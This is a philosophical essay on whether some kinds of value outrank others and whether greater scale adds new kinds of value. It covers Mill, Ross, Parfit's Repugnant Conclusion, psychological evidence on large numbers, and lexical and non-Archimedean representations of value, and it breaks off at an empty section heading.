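# Whether some kinds of value outrank others, and whether greater scale adds new kinds of value

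## What does it mean for one kind of value to outrank another, or for scale to add a new kind?

Value theory is the part of philosophy that asks what makes outcomes good and which outcomes are better than others. One of its questions is whether some kinds of good outrank others, so that no amount of the lower kind can make up for a lack of the higher. Another is whether using more matter and energy for good ends can produce kinds of value that a smaller amount cannot, or only more of the same kinds.

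In 1927, the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared two lives in a way that illustrates the first question. One lasts a million years and is rich throughout in knowledge, virtue, love, pleasure and intensity of consciousness. The other is the life of an oyster-like creature that is barely conscious, is incapable of virtue or love, and feels very slightly more pleasure than pain, but this life can last as long as we like. McTaggart thought that the oyster-like life would be the better of the two if it lasted long enough. If every year adds a little good, and the amount added never shrinks, the total must eventually exceed any fixed sum. He expected many readers to find this conclusion repugnant, as Nebel (2022) does in *Totalism without Repugnance*. But anyone who rejects it has to say which step of the argument is wrong, and some definitions help with that.

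### The relations

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguish two ways in which one kind of good, A, might outrank another, B, when more of either is better than less. A is *strongly superior* to B if any amount of A, however small, is better than any amount of B, however large. Someone who thinks one honest act is better than any amount of sensual pleasure takes virtue to be strongly superior to pleasure. A is *weakly superior* to B if some amount of A is better than any amount of B. For example, someone might think that enough hot baths would be better than a single afternoon of friendship, but that no number of baths would be better than a lifetime of friendship.

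The opposing idea is the *Archimedean property*, which holds when, for any amount of A, some amount of B is at least as good. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give the example of a traveller who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but would presumably choose Copenhagen if the stay there were long enough. The name comes from the fact that, for any positive numbers *x* and *y*, some whole-number multiple of *x* is at least as large as *y*. Most everyday trade-offs seem to have this property, so the claim that some goods are exceptions needs an argument.

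To make their definitions precise, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz count objects rather than amounts. An object *e* is strongly superior to an object *e′* if *e* is better than any number of objects of the same type as *e′*. It is weakly superior if, for some number *m*, a whole made of *m* objects of *e*'s type is better than any number of *e′*-objects. Strong superiority entails weak superiority, since *m* can be one, but weak superiority does not entail strong. However, if *m* of the higher objects together are better than any number of the lower, then the bundle of *m*, taken as a single object, is strongly superior to the lower one. Whether a superiority counts as weak or strong can therefore depend on how much one treats as a single unit. The definition also implies that one *e* may be worse than one *e′* even though *e* is weakly superior, an odd consequence that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz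 accept for the sake of simplicity. For example, a week of learning the violin might be worse than a week at the beach, even if thirty years of playing it would be better than any length of time at the beach.

A *lexical ranking* is a more definite structure. The name refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. Nebel states the standard version with pairs of numbers. Let each life have a value *i* along an important dimension (virtue, knowledge and friendship, perhaps) and a value *t* along a trivial one (mild sensory pleasures). Then

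The pair (*i*₁, *t*₁) is at least as good as (*i*₂, *t*₂) if and only if either *i*₁ > *i*₂, or *i*₁ = *i*₂ and *t*₁ ≥ *t*₂.

A life at (3, 10) is better than a life at (2, 1,000,000), because 3 is more than 2 and the second numbers matter only when the first are equal. It is worse than a life at (3, 11), because the first numbers are equal and 10 is less than 11. If the oyster-like creature scores zero on the first, more important dimension, its life will never be better than one with a positive score on that dimension, however long it lasts.

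Terms for superiority vary, and include "higher goods", "discontinuity", "trumping" and "lexicality". James Griffin, who distinguished strong from weak superiority in 1986, called the first "trumping" and the second "discontinuity", but Jesper Ryberg later used "discontinuity" for something close to the strong relation. Knutsson (2016) uses "lexicality" for all of these relations because more people know the word, and notes that Wlodek Rabinowicz would probably object. The objection would be reasonable, because weak superiority doesn't require a lexical ordering, in which one good is compared first and the other matters only in a tie. Suppose that the value of friendship approaches 100 as its amount grows, and the value of sweets approaches 10. Enough friendship is then better than any quantity of sweets, so friendship is weakly superior. But both goods are measured on one scale, and a very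 small amount of friendship can be worth less than a large number of sweets.

None of these definitions specifies what is being ranked. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out, one can rank experiences by how pleasant they are, pleasures by how much they contribute to a person's life, or lives by how much they contribute to the goodness of a population. Superiority could hold in any one of these rankings without holding in the others. Someone might think that a life with enough trivial pleasures is always better than a life of fine ones, and still deny that any number of these trivial lives adds as much to the value of a world as a life of fine pleasures does. The claim that love outranks comfort is therefore incomplete unless we know whether it is about what is good, period, or what is good for somebody.

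### From Hutcheson to the Repugnant Conclusion

The belief in superior goods is much older than the terminology. Francis Hutcheson, in work published posthumously in 1755, wrote that some enjoyments, even when not of the highest degree, are "incomparably more excellent" than the most intense and lasting lower ones. Crisp (2019), in *Shaftesbury, Hutcheson and Mill on Pleasure*, treats him as a precursor of John Stuart Mill and finds a ranking of mental over bodily pleasures in the Earl of Shaftesbury a generation earlier. Mill held in 1863 that one pleasure is superior in quality to another if competent judges would not give it up for any quantity of the other. In 1907 Franz Brentano thought it quite possible that a class of goods could increase without end and never exceed a given finite good, and he credited Pascal with a similar view. W. D. Ross, in 1930, placed virtue at a point on the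 scale of value that pleasure never reaches. In 1986 Griffin applied the comparison to a single life, claiming that fifty years with satisfying personal relations, some understanding, beauty and accomplishment outrank any number of years at the level of just barely living. Derek Parfit similarly ranked a hundred years of extremely high quality, his "Century of Ecstasy", above an eternal life of muzak and potatoes that same year. The typical claim has grown more cautious over time. Ross asserted strong superiority, whereas Griffin and Parfit needed only the weak kind, and Knutsson observes that recent defenders tend to speak less of virtue than of rich lives that combine many goods.

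The recent interest owes most to a problem about populations that Parfit set out in 1984. He named it the *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better, other things being equal. His original wording, quoted in *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019), starts from a population of at least ten billion. If each of ten billion excellent lives has a value of 100, their total value is one trillion. If each life barely worth living has a value of 1, any population of more than a trillion such lives has a larger total. Classical total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them, so it implies that the larger population is better. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) compared that population to a vast heap of milk bottles with one drop in each, which might hold more milk than a few full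 ones.

Henry Sidgwick, McTaggart and C. D. Broad all noted the implication before Parfit. It is a problem for non-utilitarians too. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz argue that appealing to other values, such as justice or beauty, doesn't help, because the two populations differ only in the number of people and their welfare. Any theory that gives welfare some weight when all else is equal has to rank the two populations somehow.

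The Repugnant Conclusion is in effect the Archimedean property applied to lives, so it bears directly on superiority. One can avoid it by denying that lives barely worth living add any value, or by holding that each extra life adds less than the one before, so that the total never passes a ceiling. But the first view implies that we should be indifferent to, or even regret, the existence of a person whose life is worth living. The second makes the value of a new life depend on how many others there are, perhaps on distant planets. Superiority offers a third option, on which every additional life worth living makes the world better by an amount that does not shrink, yet no number of barely good lives is better than enough excellent ones. Population ethicists call this a *lexical view*, and Parfit came to defend a version of it. It also fits McTaggart's oyster case, where the barely good years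 belong to one creature instead of many. Nebel takes this as a reason to look for an answer in what the excellent lives contain, since an explanation based on the number of lives would not apply to the oyster.

### What more resources might add

In the Repugnant Conclusion, the larger world counts as better only because it has more people, and it need not contain anything the smaller world lacks. The second question is whether greater scale can also add new kinds of value. At small scales it plainly can, since a friendship needs at least two people and a scientific tradition needs many more. It is an open question whether anything comparable happens beyond the scale of present human life, or whether a civilisation with the energy of a galaxy would have only more friendships and more science.

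"Scale" here can mean three things. The first is more beings. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss minds that run on computers, whose numbers could grow very quickly because software is easy to copy. The second is larger minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds ranging from insect-like ones to single minds with more computational throughput than today's entire human population. The third is larger or more varied worlds, where any new value would lie in the whole (a long history, or a great diversity of cultures) rather than in any one inhabitant. A planet with a trillion copies of one contented insect is large only in the first sense. More beings and larger minds also draw on the same limited resources. Shulman and Bostrom reason that the greatest total welfare comes from vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare rises more slowly with a mind's size than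 the resources needed to build it, and from a few giant minds if welfare rises faster.

Discussions of value at very large scales often use the idea of *optimised matter*, which is matter and energy arranged to produce as much value as possible by some standard. When the standard is pleasure alone, the usual word is "hedonium", which the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry traces to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. "Utilitronium" is usually the broader term, for matter optimised for whatever has utility. The AI Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* entry describes such matter as relatively homogeneous, but adds that no homogeneous arrangement would be optimal for more complex values. If pleasure is the only good and only the total counts, the best use of a galaxy may be to repeat one excellent pattern throughout it. If there are several goods, and some of them consist in relations between unlike things,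 a galaxy of copies would lack some of the possible value. But a standard that calls for variety does not by itself show that any *new* kind of good is needed, since it may call only for the old kinds in the right mixture.

The answer also depends on how finely one sorts goods into kinds. Shulman and Bostrom raise the possibility of states of bliss that no human brain could have. One person could reasonably call that a new kind of value, and another could call it more intense pleasure. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz allow intense and mild pleasures to count as two kinds, even for a hedonist who thinks that pleasures differ only in intensity and duration. The claim that scale adds a new kind of value therefore has little content until its author explains what separates one kind from another and why a smaller stock of resources could not produce even a little of the new one.

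Whether some kinds of value outrank others and whether greater scale adds new kinds are independent questions, and each of the four combinations of answers is a recognisable position. A total utilitarian who thinks pleasure is the only good, and measures all of it on one scale, answers no to both, because no unit of pleasure outranks another and greater scale only adds more of them. On this type of view, as *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* puts it, any quantity of value is attainable with enough happy people. How fast the best attainable total grows with resources is a separate matter. A follower of Ross may answer yes to the first question and no to the second, thinking that virtue outranks pleasure and that a galactic civilisation would contain a great deal of both but no new kind of value.

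It is just as coherent to hold that scale adds a new kind of value that doesn't outrank the old ones. Suppose that only very large minds can feel the bliss that Shulman and Bostrom describe, that it differs in kind from human joy, and that an hour of it is worth a million hours of ordinary happiness. Then scale has added a new kind of value, but enough ordinary happiness is still at least as good. Finally, someone may accept both that some existing goods outrank others and that scale adds new ones, holding for instance that understanding outranks comfort and that a planet-sized mind could have a form of understanding that smaller minds can't. Even this person need not rank every new good highest. Scale might also add a new and wonderful sort of comfort that still ranks below the modest understanding humans already have.

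## Why have philosophers thought that no amount of a lower good can match a higher one?

Most arguments for ranking one good above another start with a philosopher describing two pleasures or two lives and asking which is better, then whether more of the worse one would change the answer. If we would still prefer the better one to any amount of the worse, that is some evidence that it is superior. The kind of superiority this supports depends on how much of the higher good is being compared. Preferring a lifetime of friendship to any amount of a lower good can support weak superiority, but strong superiority would have to hold even for a minute of friendship, which is much harder to believe.

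### Mill's judges

Mill thought that pleasure and the absence of pain were the only things good in themselves. Critics had long complained that such views make human life no better than a pig's. In *Utilitarianism* he replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that we can find out which of two pleasures is higher in quality by asking people who have experienced both. He wrote that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of these judges prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to. He then described a stronger preference, in which the judges know that the first pleasure brings more discontent but still would not give it up for any quantity of the other that "their nature is capable of". In that case, he thought, the difference in quality is so great that quantity hardly matters.

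Scholars disagree about which of these is the real test (Beaumont 2021, *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*). Some, including Christoph Schmidt-Petri, think the first version is enough. On this reading, calling opera a higher-quality pleasure than sunbathing means only that a given quantity of pleasure from opera is better than the same quantity of pleasure from sunbathing. Enough sunbathing might still be better than an evening at the opera, so a pleasure can have higher quality without being even weakly superior. Others, including Jonathan Riley and Crisp, think a higher pleasure must also meet the demanding condition.

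Beaumont sides with the second group, partly because of how Mill wrote. Mill claimed that a difference in quality could mean only one thing, so he is unlikely to have been offering two rival tests. He had also criticised Jeremy Bentham for refusing to overstate a point slightly in one sentence and correct it in the next, which suggests that he saw nothing wrong with doing so himself. And in a diary entry of 1854 he wrote that "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower". Riley and Beaumont both stress that Mill put no limit on this claim. Still, it is a short remark in a diary, and someone who would rather hear one good concert than three bad ones could agree with it while thinking that three hundred bad ones would be better than the one good one.

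Riley defends the strongest reading of Mill. In *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part II* (2009), he argues that one pleasure is superior to another in Mill's sense if and only if even a bit of it is more pleasant than any finite quantity of the other. This relation is strong superiority, and Riley thinks it also explains the structure of Mill's politics. In *What are Millian Qualitative Superiorities?* (2008), he connects it to the absolute priority that a code of justice, with equal rights and duties for everyone, has over competing considerations.

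Mill's wording is a problem for this reading. The judges refuse any quantity of the lower pleasure *that their nature is capable of*, and one person can have only so much pleasure. Riley takes the phrase to mean any finite amount. Beaumont replies that the passage, taken alone, supports only the weaker claim that the smallest amount of the higher pleasure is better than as much of the lower as anyone could experience in one life. The difference matters when we consider more than one life. Suppose that a human life with very little mental pleasure is better than the most contented life a pig could have. On Riley's reading, it is also better than the lives of a billion contented pigs. The weaker reading leaves open whether those billion lives together are better. If they are, the Archimedean property could hold after all, and Mill's ranking would be neither strong nor weak superiority as Arrhenius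 and Rabinowicz define them.

Even the weaker claim can seem absurd. Beaumont adapts an example from Elizabeth Anderson that compares three lives. The first has plenty of pleasure from books but none from dessert, and the second is the reverse. The third has slightly less reading than the first and as much dessert as the second. Many people would prefer the first life to the second but the third to both, which they couldn't do if the smallest loss of reading outweighed any gain in dessert.

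Beaumont answers that Mill may have been ranking whole ways of living rather than single pleasures such as reading and dessert. Mill's main examples compare what he called modes of existence, such as the life of a human and the life of a pig, or the life of an intelligent person and the life of a fool. If quality belongs to the enjoyment of a whole way of living, a reader who gives up a chapter for a slice of cake has not traded a higher pleasure for a lower one, because both pleasures belong to the same way of living. The smallest amount of a human mode of existence might be a day, a week or longer. Beaumont notes that when the smallest unit is this large, the distinction between strong and weak superiority may matter less. This interpretation makes Mill's view more plausible but less informative, because we can no longer use it to judge whether the pleasure of reading outranks the pleasure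 of cake.

A similar problem arises for populations. If quality always outweighs quantity, then the existence of one person would be better than the existence of any number of happy people whose lives are of marginally lower quality. Beaumont calls this the "Extreme Conclusion". It is at least as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion, so anyone who wants to use Mill to avoid the latter has to be careful about which differences in quality count.

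One might also doubt that asking judges could establish a claim about *any* amount of a lower pleasure, since no judge has experienced an unlimited quantity of one. A judge who says she wouldn't give up music for any quantity of massage is extrapolating from the massages she has had. Her answer is good evidence that music is better than a lot of massage, but much weaker evidence about quantities that no one has experienced. The test also doesn't directly help with goods that no one has experienced at all.

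It's also unclear whether her preference is about pleasure. She might refuse to give up philosophy because she cares about the truth, even if philosophy is not especially pleasant. Anderson concludes that Mill's appeal to quality is an appeal to something other than pleasure, which a hedonist isn't entitled to make. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find a related tension. If the higher pleasures are more valuable than any quantity of the lower ones without being more pleasant, then more pleasure isn't always better, but Mill's "Greatest Happiness Principle" seems to require that it is. The tension disappears if the higher pleasures are also more pleasant than any quantity of the lower. Crisp suggested to them that Mill may have thought this, taking the degree of a pleasure to depend on its quality as well as its quantity. A non-hedonist can ignore this problem, because if knowledge outranks pleasure,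 it is a superior good whether or not it is pleasant.

### Ross on virtue and pleasure

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross named virtue, knowledge and, with certain limitations, pleasure as the main things that are good in themselves, so he didn't have to fit his ranking into a theory on which only pleasure is good. By virtue he meant acting, or being disposed to act, from motives such as the desire to do one's duty or to save others from pain. He thought it likely that no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue. Unlike Mill, he left little doubt that he was asserting strong superiority.

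Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, finds two arguments for this claim in Ross's work. One is that we are constantly aware of a duty to become better people, but rarely if ever aware of a duty to get pleasure for ourselves. Ross inferred that virtue is infinitely superior to pleasure, so no gain in pleasure could make up for a loss of virtue.

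This inference has two problems. First, Ross himself offered a different explanation of why we don't feel a duty to seek our own pleasure. He thought that seeing an act as a duty takes some reflection, and that we are already drawn to our own pleasure so strongly that we don't stop to reflect. If he was right, the missing sense of duty is a fact about human motivation and tells us little about how good pleasure is. Second, even if we have no duty to seek our own pleasure, it doesn't follow that virtue is infinitely better than pleasure. We might be free to give up our own pleasure, whatever its value, just as we are free to give away our own money.

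Skelton adds that the argument is least convincing about pain. Suppose someone needs a medicine to prevent a serious illness, and could get it by lying to a person who has more than he needs. The lie would make her character very slightly worse. Lying seems at least permissible, and may even be her duty, but on Ross's view no amount of avoided suffering could make up for the loss of virtue.

Ross's other argument is about cruelty. He thought that if pleasure and virtue were commensurable, intense enough enjoyment of a cruel act would make the whole state of affairs good, and he took it to be clear that no amount of enjoyment could do this. Skelton's first reply is that enjoyment sometimes can, at least in minor cases. If we laugh at a friend's small misfortune, the pleasure may well outweigh the slight unkindness.

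We don't want to say the same about torture, but we can avoid it without accepting Ross's ranking. Skelton borrows a suggestion from Thomas Hurka that each additional unit of pleasure might add less value than the one before, until further units add nothing. The total value of the torturer's pleasure would then have a limit, and the badness of his cruelty could exceed it. The badness of a trivial unkindness might not, so this gives us at most an analogue of weak superiority, on which serious cruelty outweighs any amount of pleasure but not every unkindness has to. One could also deny that the torturer's pleasure has any value. Ross himself did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, since he thought that only innocent pleasures are good. But if pleasure in cruelty isn't good, the example can't show that virtue outranks pleasures that are good.

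The most direct objection to Ross goes back to H. H. Price in 1931. Ross's view implies that a world with a very small amount of virtue and a great deal of pain is better than a world with an enormous surplus of pleasure but slightly less virtue, because someone has committed one more venial sin. This is hard to believe. It is a good objection to strong superiority but not to weak superiority, because someone can think that the moral achievements of a whole civilisation outrank any amount of pleasure and still think that one white lie would be worth telling to end a famine.

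Ross revised the claim in *The Foundations of Ethics* (1939) but did not withdraw it. In 1930 he had placed virtue and pleasure on a single scale, with virtue starting at a point that pleasure never reaches. He later gave up the single scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to William David Ross* explains. He now thought that virtue and intellectual and artistic activity are good because they are worthy of admiration, while other people's innocent pleasure is good in another sense, because it is right for us to take satisfaction in it. He no longer thought that our own pleasure gives us any reason to pursue it. If virtue and pleasure are good in different senses, then adding more pleasure never brings us closer to the goodness of virtue. Ross thought that this vindicated the common belief that no amount of pleasure can outweigh a good activity. He also thought it allowed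 him to hold that the duty to produce what is intrinsically good always comes before the duty to produce pleasure for others.

It's not clear why this should follow. David Phillips, quoted by Skelton, asks why virtue and pleasure being good in different senses should make virtue the greater good when we are deciding what to aim at. The difference might just as well mean that they can't be compared, or that we have to weigh them case by case. Ross doesn't seem to have been fully satisfied with the distinction either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he returned in *Kant's Ethical Theory* (1954) to the view that all good things are good in the same way. Without the two senses, he could no longer give the 1939 defence.

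The ranking also seems to fit poorly with Ross's account of duty, which holds that any duty can be outweighed by others. For example, we may break a trivial promise to meet a friend if doing so could prevent a serious accident. Skelton thinks Ross should have treated goods the same way. He imagines a philanthropist who could befriend some very rich people and persuade them to give much of their wealth to effective charities. Their company would make the philanthropist's character slightly worse, but their money would prevent a great deal of suffering among the world's poorest people. If Ross was right, the small loss of virtue would outweigh this benefit however many people the money could help. Ross's arguments don't justify such a strong conclusion, and his ranking seems to rest mainly on his conviction that virtue is a higher sort of thing than pleasure.

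### Whole lives instead of single goods

More recent defenders usually compare whole lives, which makes their claims easier to accept. The best-known example comes from Crisp's 1997 book on Mill's *Utilitarianism*. In it, you are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and popularity, and die at seventy-seven. The oyster will have only a mild sensual pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you choose Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like. If pleasure is all that matters, and each hour of the oyster's life adds the same small amount, a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's, yet most of us would still choose Haydn.

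McTaggart considered almost the same choice seventy years earlier and drew the opposite conclusion, so the example can't persuade everyone. But suppose that we do choose Haydn. Our choice supports weak superiority, because it favours a large amount of the higher good, seventy-seven years of a very good life, over an unlimited amount of a mild pleasure. It doesn't show whether one afternoon of Haydn's life would also be better than the oyster's millions of years. (One could treat Haydn's whole life as a single unit and call it strongly superior to an hour of oyster life, but that would only change how we count.) Nor does it show which of the goods in Haydn's life accounts for our choice. He has music, friends, honour and a cheerful temperament, and someone who would choose his life might not think that any one of these outranks the oyster's pleasure.

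Griffin's example, which compares fifty years at a very high level with any number of years of just barely living, has the same structure, and he explicitly claims only that *enough* of the higher good outranks any amount of the lower. He also explains how this is possible without relying on boredom or on the diminishing appeal of repeated pleasures. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote him rejecting the idea that the drab years matter less as they accumulate. He thinks that each additional year can be worth as much as the one before, but that the values still "cannot add up to some other value". He calls this "the suspension of addition". This describes what a believer in superior goods has to accept more than it argues for it, and one may reasonably ask what it means for a value to stay constant if it can't be added up.

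Parfit's comparison of the Century of Ecstasy with the Drab Eternity, an endless life of muzak and potatoes, is the most extreme. He grants that each day of the Drab Eternity would be worth living and would have some value for him, but claims that no amount of this value could be as good for him as the Century. This is stronger than weak superiority requires, because the Drab Eternity never ends, and on Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's definition the higher good only has to be better than any finite number of the lower ones. But Parfit makes the claim only about a large amount of the higher good, a hundred years of ecstasy. He doesn't claim that a *minute* of ecstasy would be better than the Drab Eternity, which would be much less appealing.

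Even a hedonist could accept Parfit's verdict by counting intense and faint pleasures as two kinds. The long life might then contain more pleasure in total and still be less valuable. So one can deny that the long life of the oyster or of muzak is better without accepting Mill's view that pleasures differ in quality, or the view that virtue has special value.

All three examples are about which life is better for the person who lives it. To use them against the Repugnant Conclusion, we need the further claim that what holds for years in a life also holds for lives in a population. But someone could choose Haydn's life over an oyster's life of any length and still think that a world with enough drab lives would be better than a world of excellent lives. Their reason might be that each new life is good for someone new, while another year of muzak only extends a life that already exists.

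### Do people misjudge large numbers?

To follow these examples, we have to imagine millions of years or billions of people, and we may be very bad at this. In a survey published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. On average, the three groups were willing to pay $80, $78 and $88, so saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average payment by only a tenth.

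The survey is limited as evidence about value, because what people say they would pay depends on their budgets, and some may have meant to support a good cause rather than to buy a certain number of birds. The researchers also told each group roughly what share of the bird population was at risk, from much less than 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, so someone who paid attention to the shares might have seen little difference between the groups. But no one thinks that the first 2,000 birds outrank the other 198,000. If our responses stop rising with the numbers even when the goods are all of one kind, they might also stop rising when we compare Haydn with the oyster, and what feels like a difference in kind might only be a failure to take in how long a million years is.

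John Broome and Michael Huemer have used this point to defend the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome argues that we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers, since even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people. He thinks we should rely on theory for such cases. Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), adds that people are bad at compounding small amounts. We see that one barely good life has tiny value next to an excellent one, and we still treat that value as negligible when there are a trillion such lives. He also suspects that, when we compare two populations, we ask which we would rather belong to, and we would rather have an excellent life than a drab one.

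This last suspicion doesn't apply to Haydn, to Griffin's fifty years or to the Century of Ecstasy, because the question in those cases really is which life would be better to have. The point about large numbers does apply to them. Defenders of superior goods can answer that their judgement never depended on picturing the numbers. None of us can picture a trillion pennies, but we can easily see that they are worth more than a house, because we know that the value of money adds up. So a poor grasp of large numbers doesn't by itself make us think that one thing outranks another. Similarly, we can know that no day of the Drab Eternity contains love, beauty or understanding without imagining how long a trillion days would be. If the drab life is worse because it lacks these things, then more days won't help, and saying so isn't a mistake in counting.

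I think this answer is partly successful, in that it describes a way of reaching the verdict that doesn't involve misjudging a large number.

This argument does not show that people actually reach the verdict in this way, and it does not establish superiority, because a longer series can lack a good thing and still be better. No stay in Copenhagen, however long, includes what makes Stockholm attractive, but we still think that enough days in Copenhagen would be better than a week in Stockholm. Defenders also have to claim that no amount of lesser goods could make up for the absence of love and understanding, as it could for the sights of Stockholm, and this is the claim they were trying to support.

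If the large-numbers objection succeeds, we can't trust our intuitions about trillions of lives, and so we lose one reason to reject the Repugnant Conclusion. Broome and Huemer still need separate arguments for accepting it, based on principles that we can assess without imagining enormous populations.

In *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants. They found that people preferred populations with higher total welfare, but also populations with higher average welfare. When prompted to reflect, participants showed a stronger preference for the higher total. These results complicate the use of the Repugnant Conclusion as evidence for superior goods, because a person who prefers a small population of excellent lives might be responding to the higher average without believing that excellent lives outrank barely good ones.

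Comparisons between particular populations can't directly test a claim about every possible number. A person who prefers a thousand excellent lives to a million drab ones might prefer the drab lives if there were a billion of them. A more direct test would ask whether *any* number of drab lives or years would be enough, then repeat the question as the amount of the higher good shrinks from a century to a day to a minute. People who wouldn't trade the century for any number of drab lives or years, but would trade the minute for some number, would have judged the higher good to be weakly but not strongly superior.

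## How can such a ranking be stated mathematically, and does it require infinite value?

Griffin claims that drab years keep their full value, yet no number of them is worth as much as fifty good years. This sounds contradictory, and some critics and defenders of superior goods have concluded that such a good would need infinite value. Whether they are right depends on what kind of numbers we use to measure value, and on whether the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts.

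### One number for each outcome

Let (*h*, *l*) be an outcome with *h* units of a higher good and *l* units of a lower one, and suppose we rank these pairs lexically. In economics, a utility function would assign each pair a single real number, with better outcomes always getting larger numbers. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, credits Gérard Debreu with showing in 1954 that no such function exists for this ranking when the amounts can vary continuously.

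To see why, suppose that there were such a function, *V*. The outcome (1, 1) is better than (1, 0), so *V*(1, 1) is larger than *V*(1, 0), and there is an interval between them on the number line. There is likewise an interval between *V*(2, 0) and *V*(2, 1), and it lies entirely above the first because (2, 0) is better than (1, 1). The same is true of any two levels of the higher good, even 1 and 1.0001, so every level has its own interval and no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, and intervals that don't overlap contain different fractions, so there must be at least as many fractions as levels of *h*. But we can put all the fractions in a list (a first, a second, a third and so on), and Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers. There are therefore more levels of *h* than fractions, so *V* can't exist.

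The proof uses only two amounts of the lower good, 0 and 1, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of levels of the higher good. If the higher good comes in whole units, a simple formula works:

*V*(*h*, *l*) = *h* + *l*/(*l* + 1).

The fraction is 0 when there is none of the lower good and 1/2 when there is one unit, and it approaches 1 without reaching it as the amount grows. Any amount of the lower good therefore adds less to the number than one more unit of the higher good. The outcome (2, 1,000,000) gets about 2.999999, (3, 10) gets about 3.909, (3, 11) gets about 3.917, and (4, 0) gets exactly 4, so the numbers put these outcomes in lexical order.

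The formula fails if the higher good comes in fractions of a unit. For example, (0.5, 9) gets 1.4 and (1, 0) gets only 1, although the second outcome has more of the higher good. But a different function works if all the amounts are fractions or whole numbers. All the possible outcomes can be put in a list and given weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The value of an outcome is then the total weight of the outcomes worse than it. If one outcome is better than another, its total includes the other's weight as well as the weights of everything worse than the other, so it gets a larger number. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note the standard theorem that real numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking whose levels of value can be put in a list.

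A real-valued function can represent a ranking exactly when some list of landmark outcomes separates every better outcome from every worse one, a result Mandler attributes to Garrett Birkhoff and Debreu. A ranking can pass this test even when there are too many outcomes to list. For example, *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) constructs a real-valued function for a lexical order on infinite sequences of whole numbers, which are too numerous to list. The continuous ranking fails because every level of *h* would need its own landmark, and there are too many levels to list.

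Debreu's result is therefore no obstacle for someone whose higher good comes in whole units. Nebel suggests that what matters most may be whether a life is meaningful or autonomous at all, rather than how meaningful or autonomous it is, and such lives can be counted in whole numbers. The result does apply if virtue varies continuously and the slightest increase in it outranks any amount of pleasure. This ranking also has a strange reversal that no choice of numbers can remove. Even the smallest amount of virtue is better than any amount of pleasure, but any amount of pleasure is better than no virtue at all.

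### Values that add up without being real numbers

With the formula for whole units, the first unit of the lower good adds 1/2, the second adds 1/6 and the third adds 1/12, so value is not additive. The lexical ranking itself doesn't imply that the lower good matters less as it accumulates. If we add five units of each good to any two outcomes, their order stays the same, so the ranking is separable. The contributions shrink because we are representing the ranking with real numbers, which makes the shrinking unavoidable. Karsten Klint Jensen, in a proof that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reproduce, shows that if some amount of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one, then the value of the lower good must always stay below whatever real number we give to that amount.

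The alternative is to treat the pair itself as the value. Pairs can be added one component at a time, so (3, 10) plus (2, 5) is (5, 15). Each unit of the lower good adds the same amount, (0, 1), and no number of these additions produces (1, 0). This makes sense of Griffin's claim, because the drab years do add up without limit, but in a component that only breaks ties.

Economists have used values of this kind since the 1950s. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that lists of real numbers, compared lexically, can represent any complete and transitive ranking, though the lists may have to be very long. Melvin Hausner proved a similar theorem in 1954 for choices that involve probabilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that if we drop the continuity axiom from expected utility theory, we can still compare options by their expected utility, but each utility is a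 list of numbers compared lexically. Any ranking that satisfies the other axioms but doesn't fit on a single real scale must have this form.

We can also write the pair as a single number if we allow numbers beyond the reals. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, represents the pair (*h*, *l*) by *h* + *εl*, where *ε* is a positive infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. The outcome (3, 10) becomes 3 + 10*ε* and (2, 1,000,000) becomes 2 + 1,000,000*ε*. The first is larger by 1 − 999,990*ε*, which is positive because *ε* is less than 1/999,990.

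To show that such numbers exist, Rizza adds a new number *c* to the real numbers and requires it to be larger than each of them. For any finite set of these requirements, some real number satisfies them all. A basic theorem of logic then guarantees a number system that satisfies every requirement at once and obeys the ordinary laws of arithmetic. We can then set *ε* = 1/*c*. Many other infinitesimals, such as 2*ε*, would give the same ranking, so we can't use the size of *ε* to measure how much a lower good is worth in units of the higher.

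*Higher values and non-Archimedean additivity* (Carlson 2007) applies this approach to the debate about superior goods. Many philosophers had claimed that higher values are incompatible with additive measurement, in which the measure of two things together is the sum of their separate measures, as with length and weight. Carlson shows that the two are compatible if we represent values by sets of pairs of real numbers instead of single real numbers, and his model covers bad things as well as good. Narens (1974) had shown, for measurement in general, that in all the interesting cases the Archimedean property does not follow from the other axioms, so someone who rejects it for value can keep the rest of the theory of measurement.

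### A lower good with a ceiling

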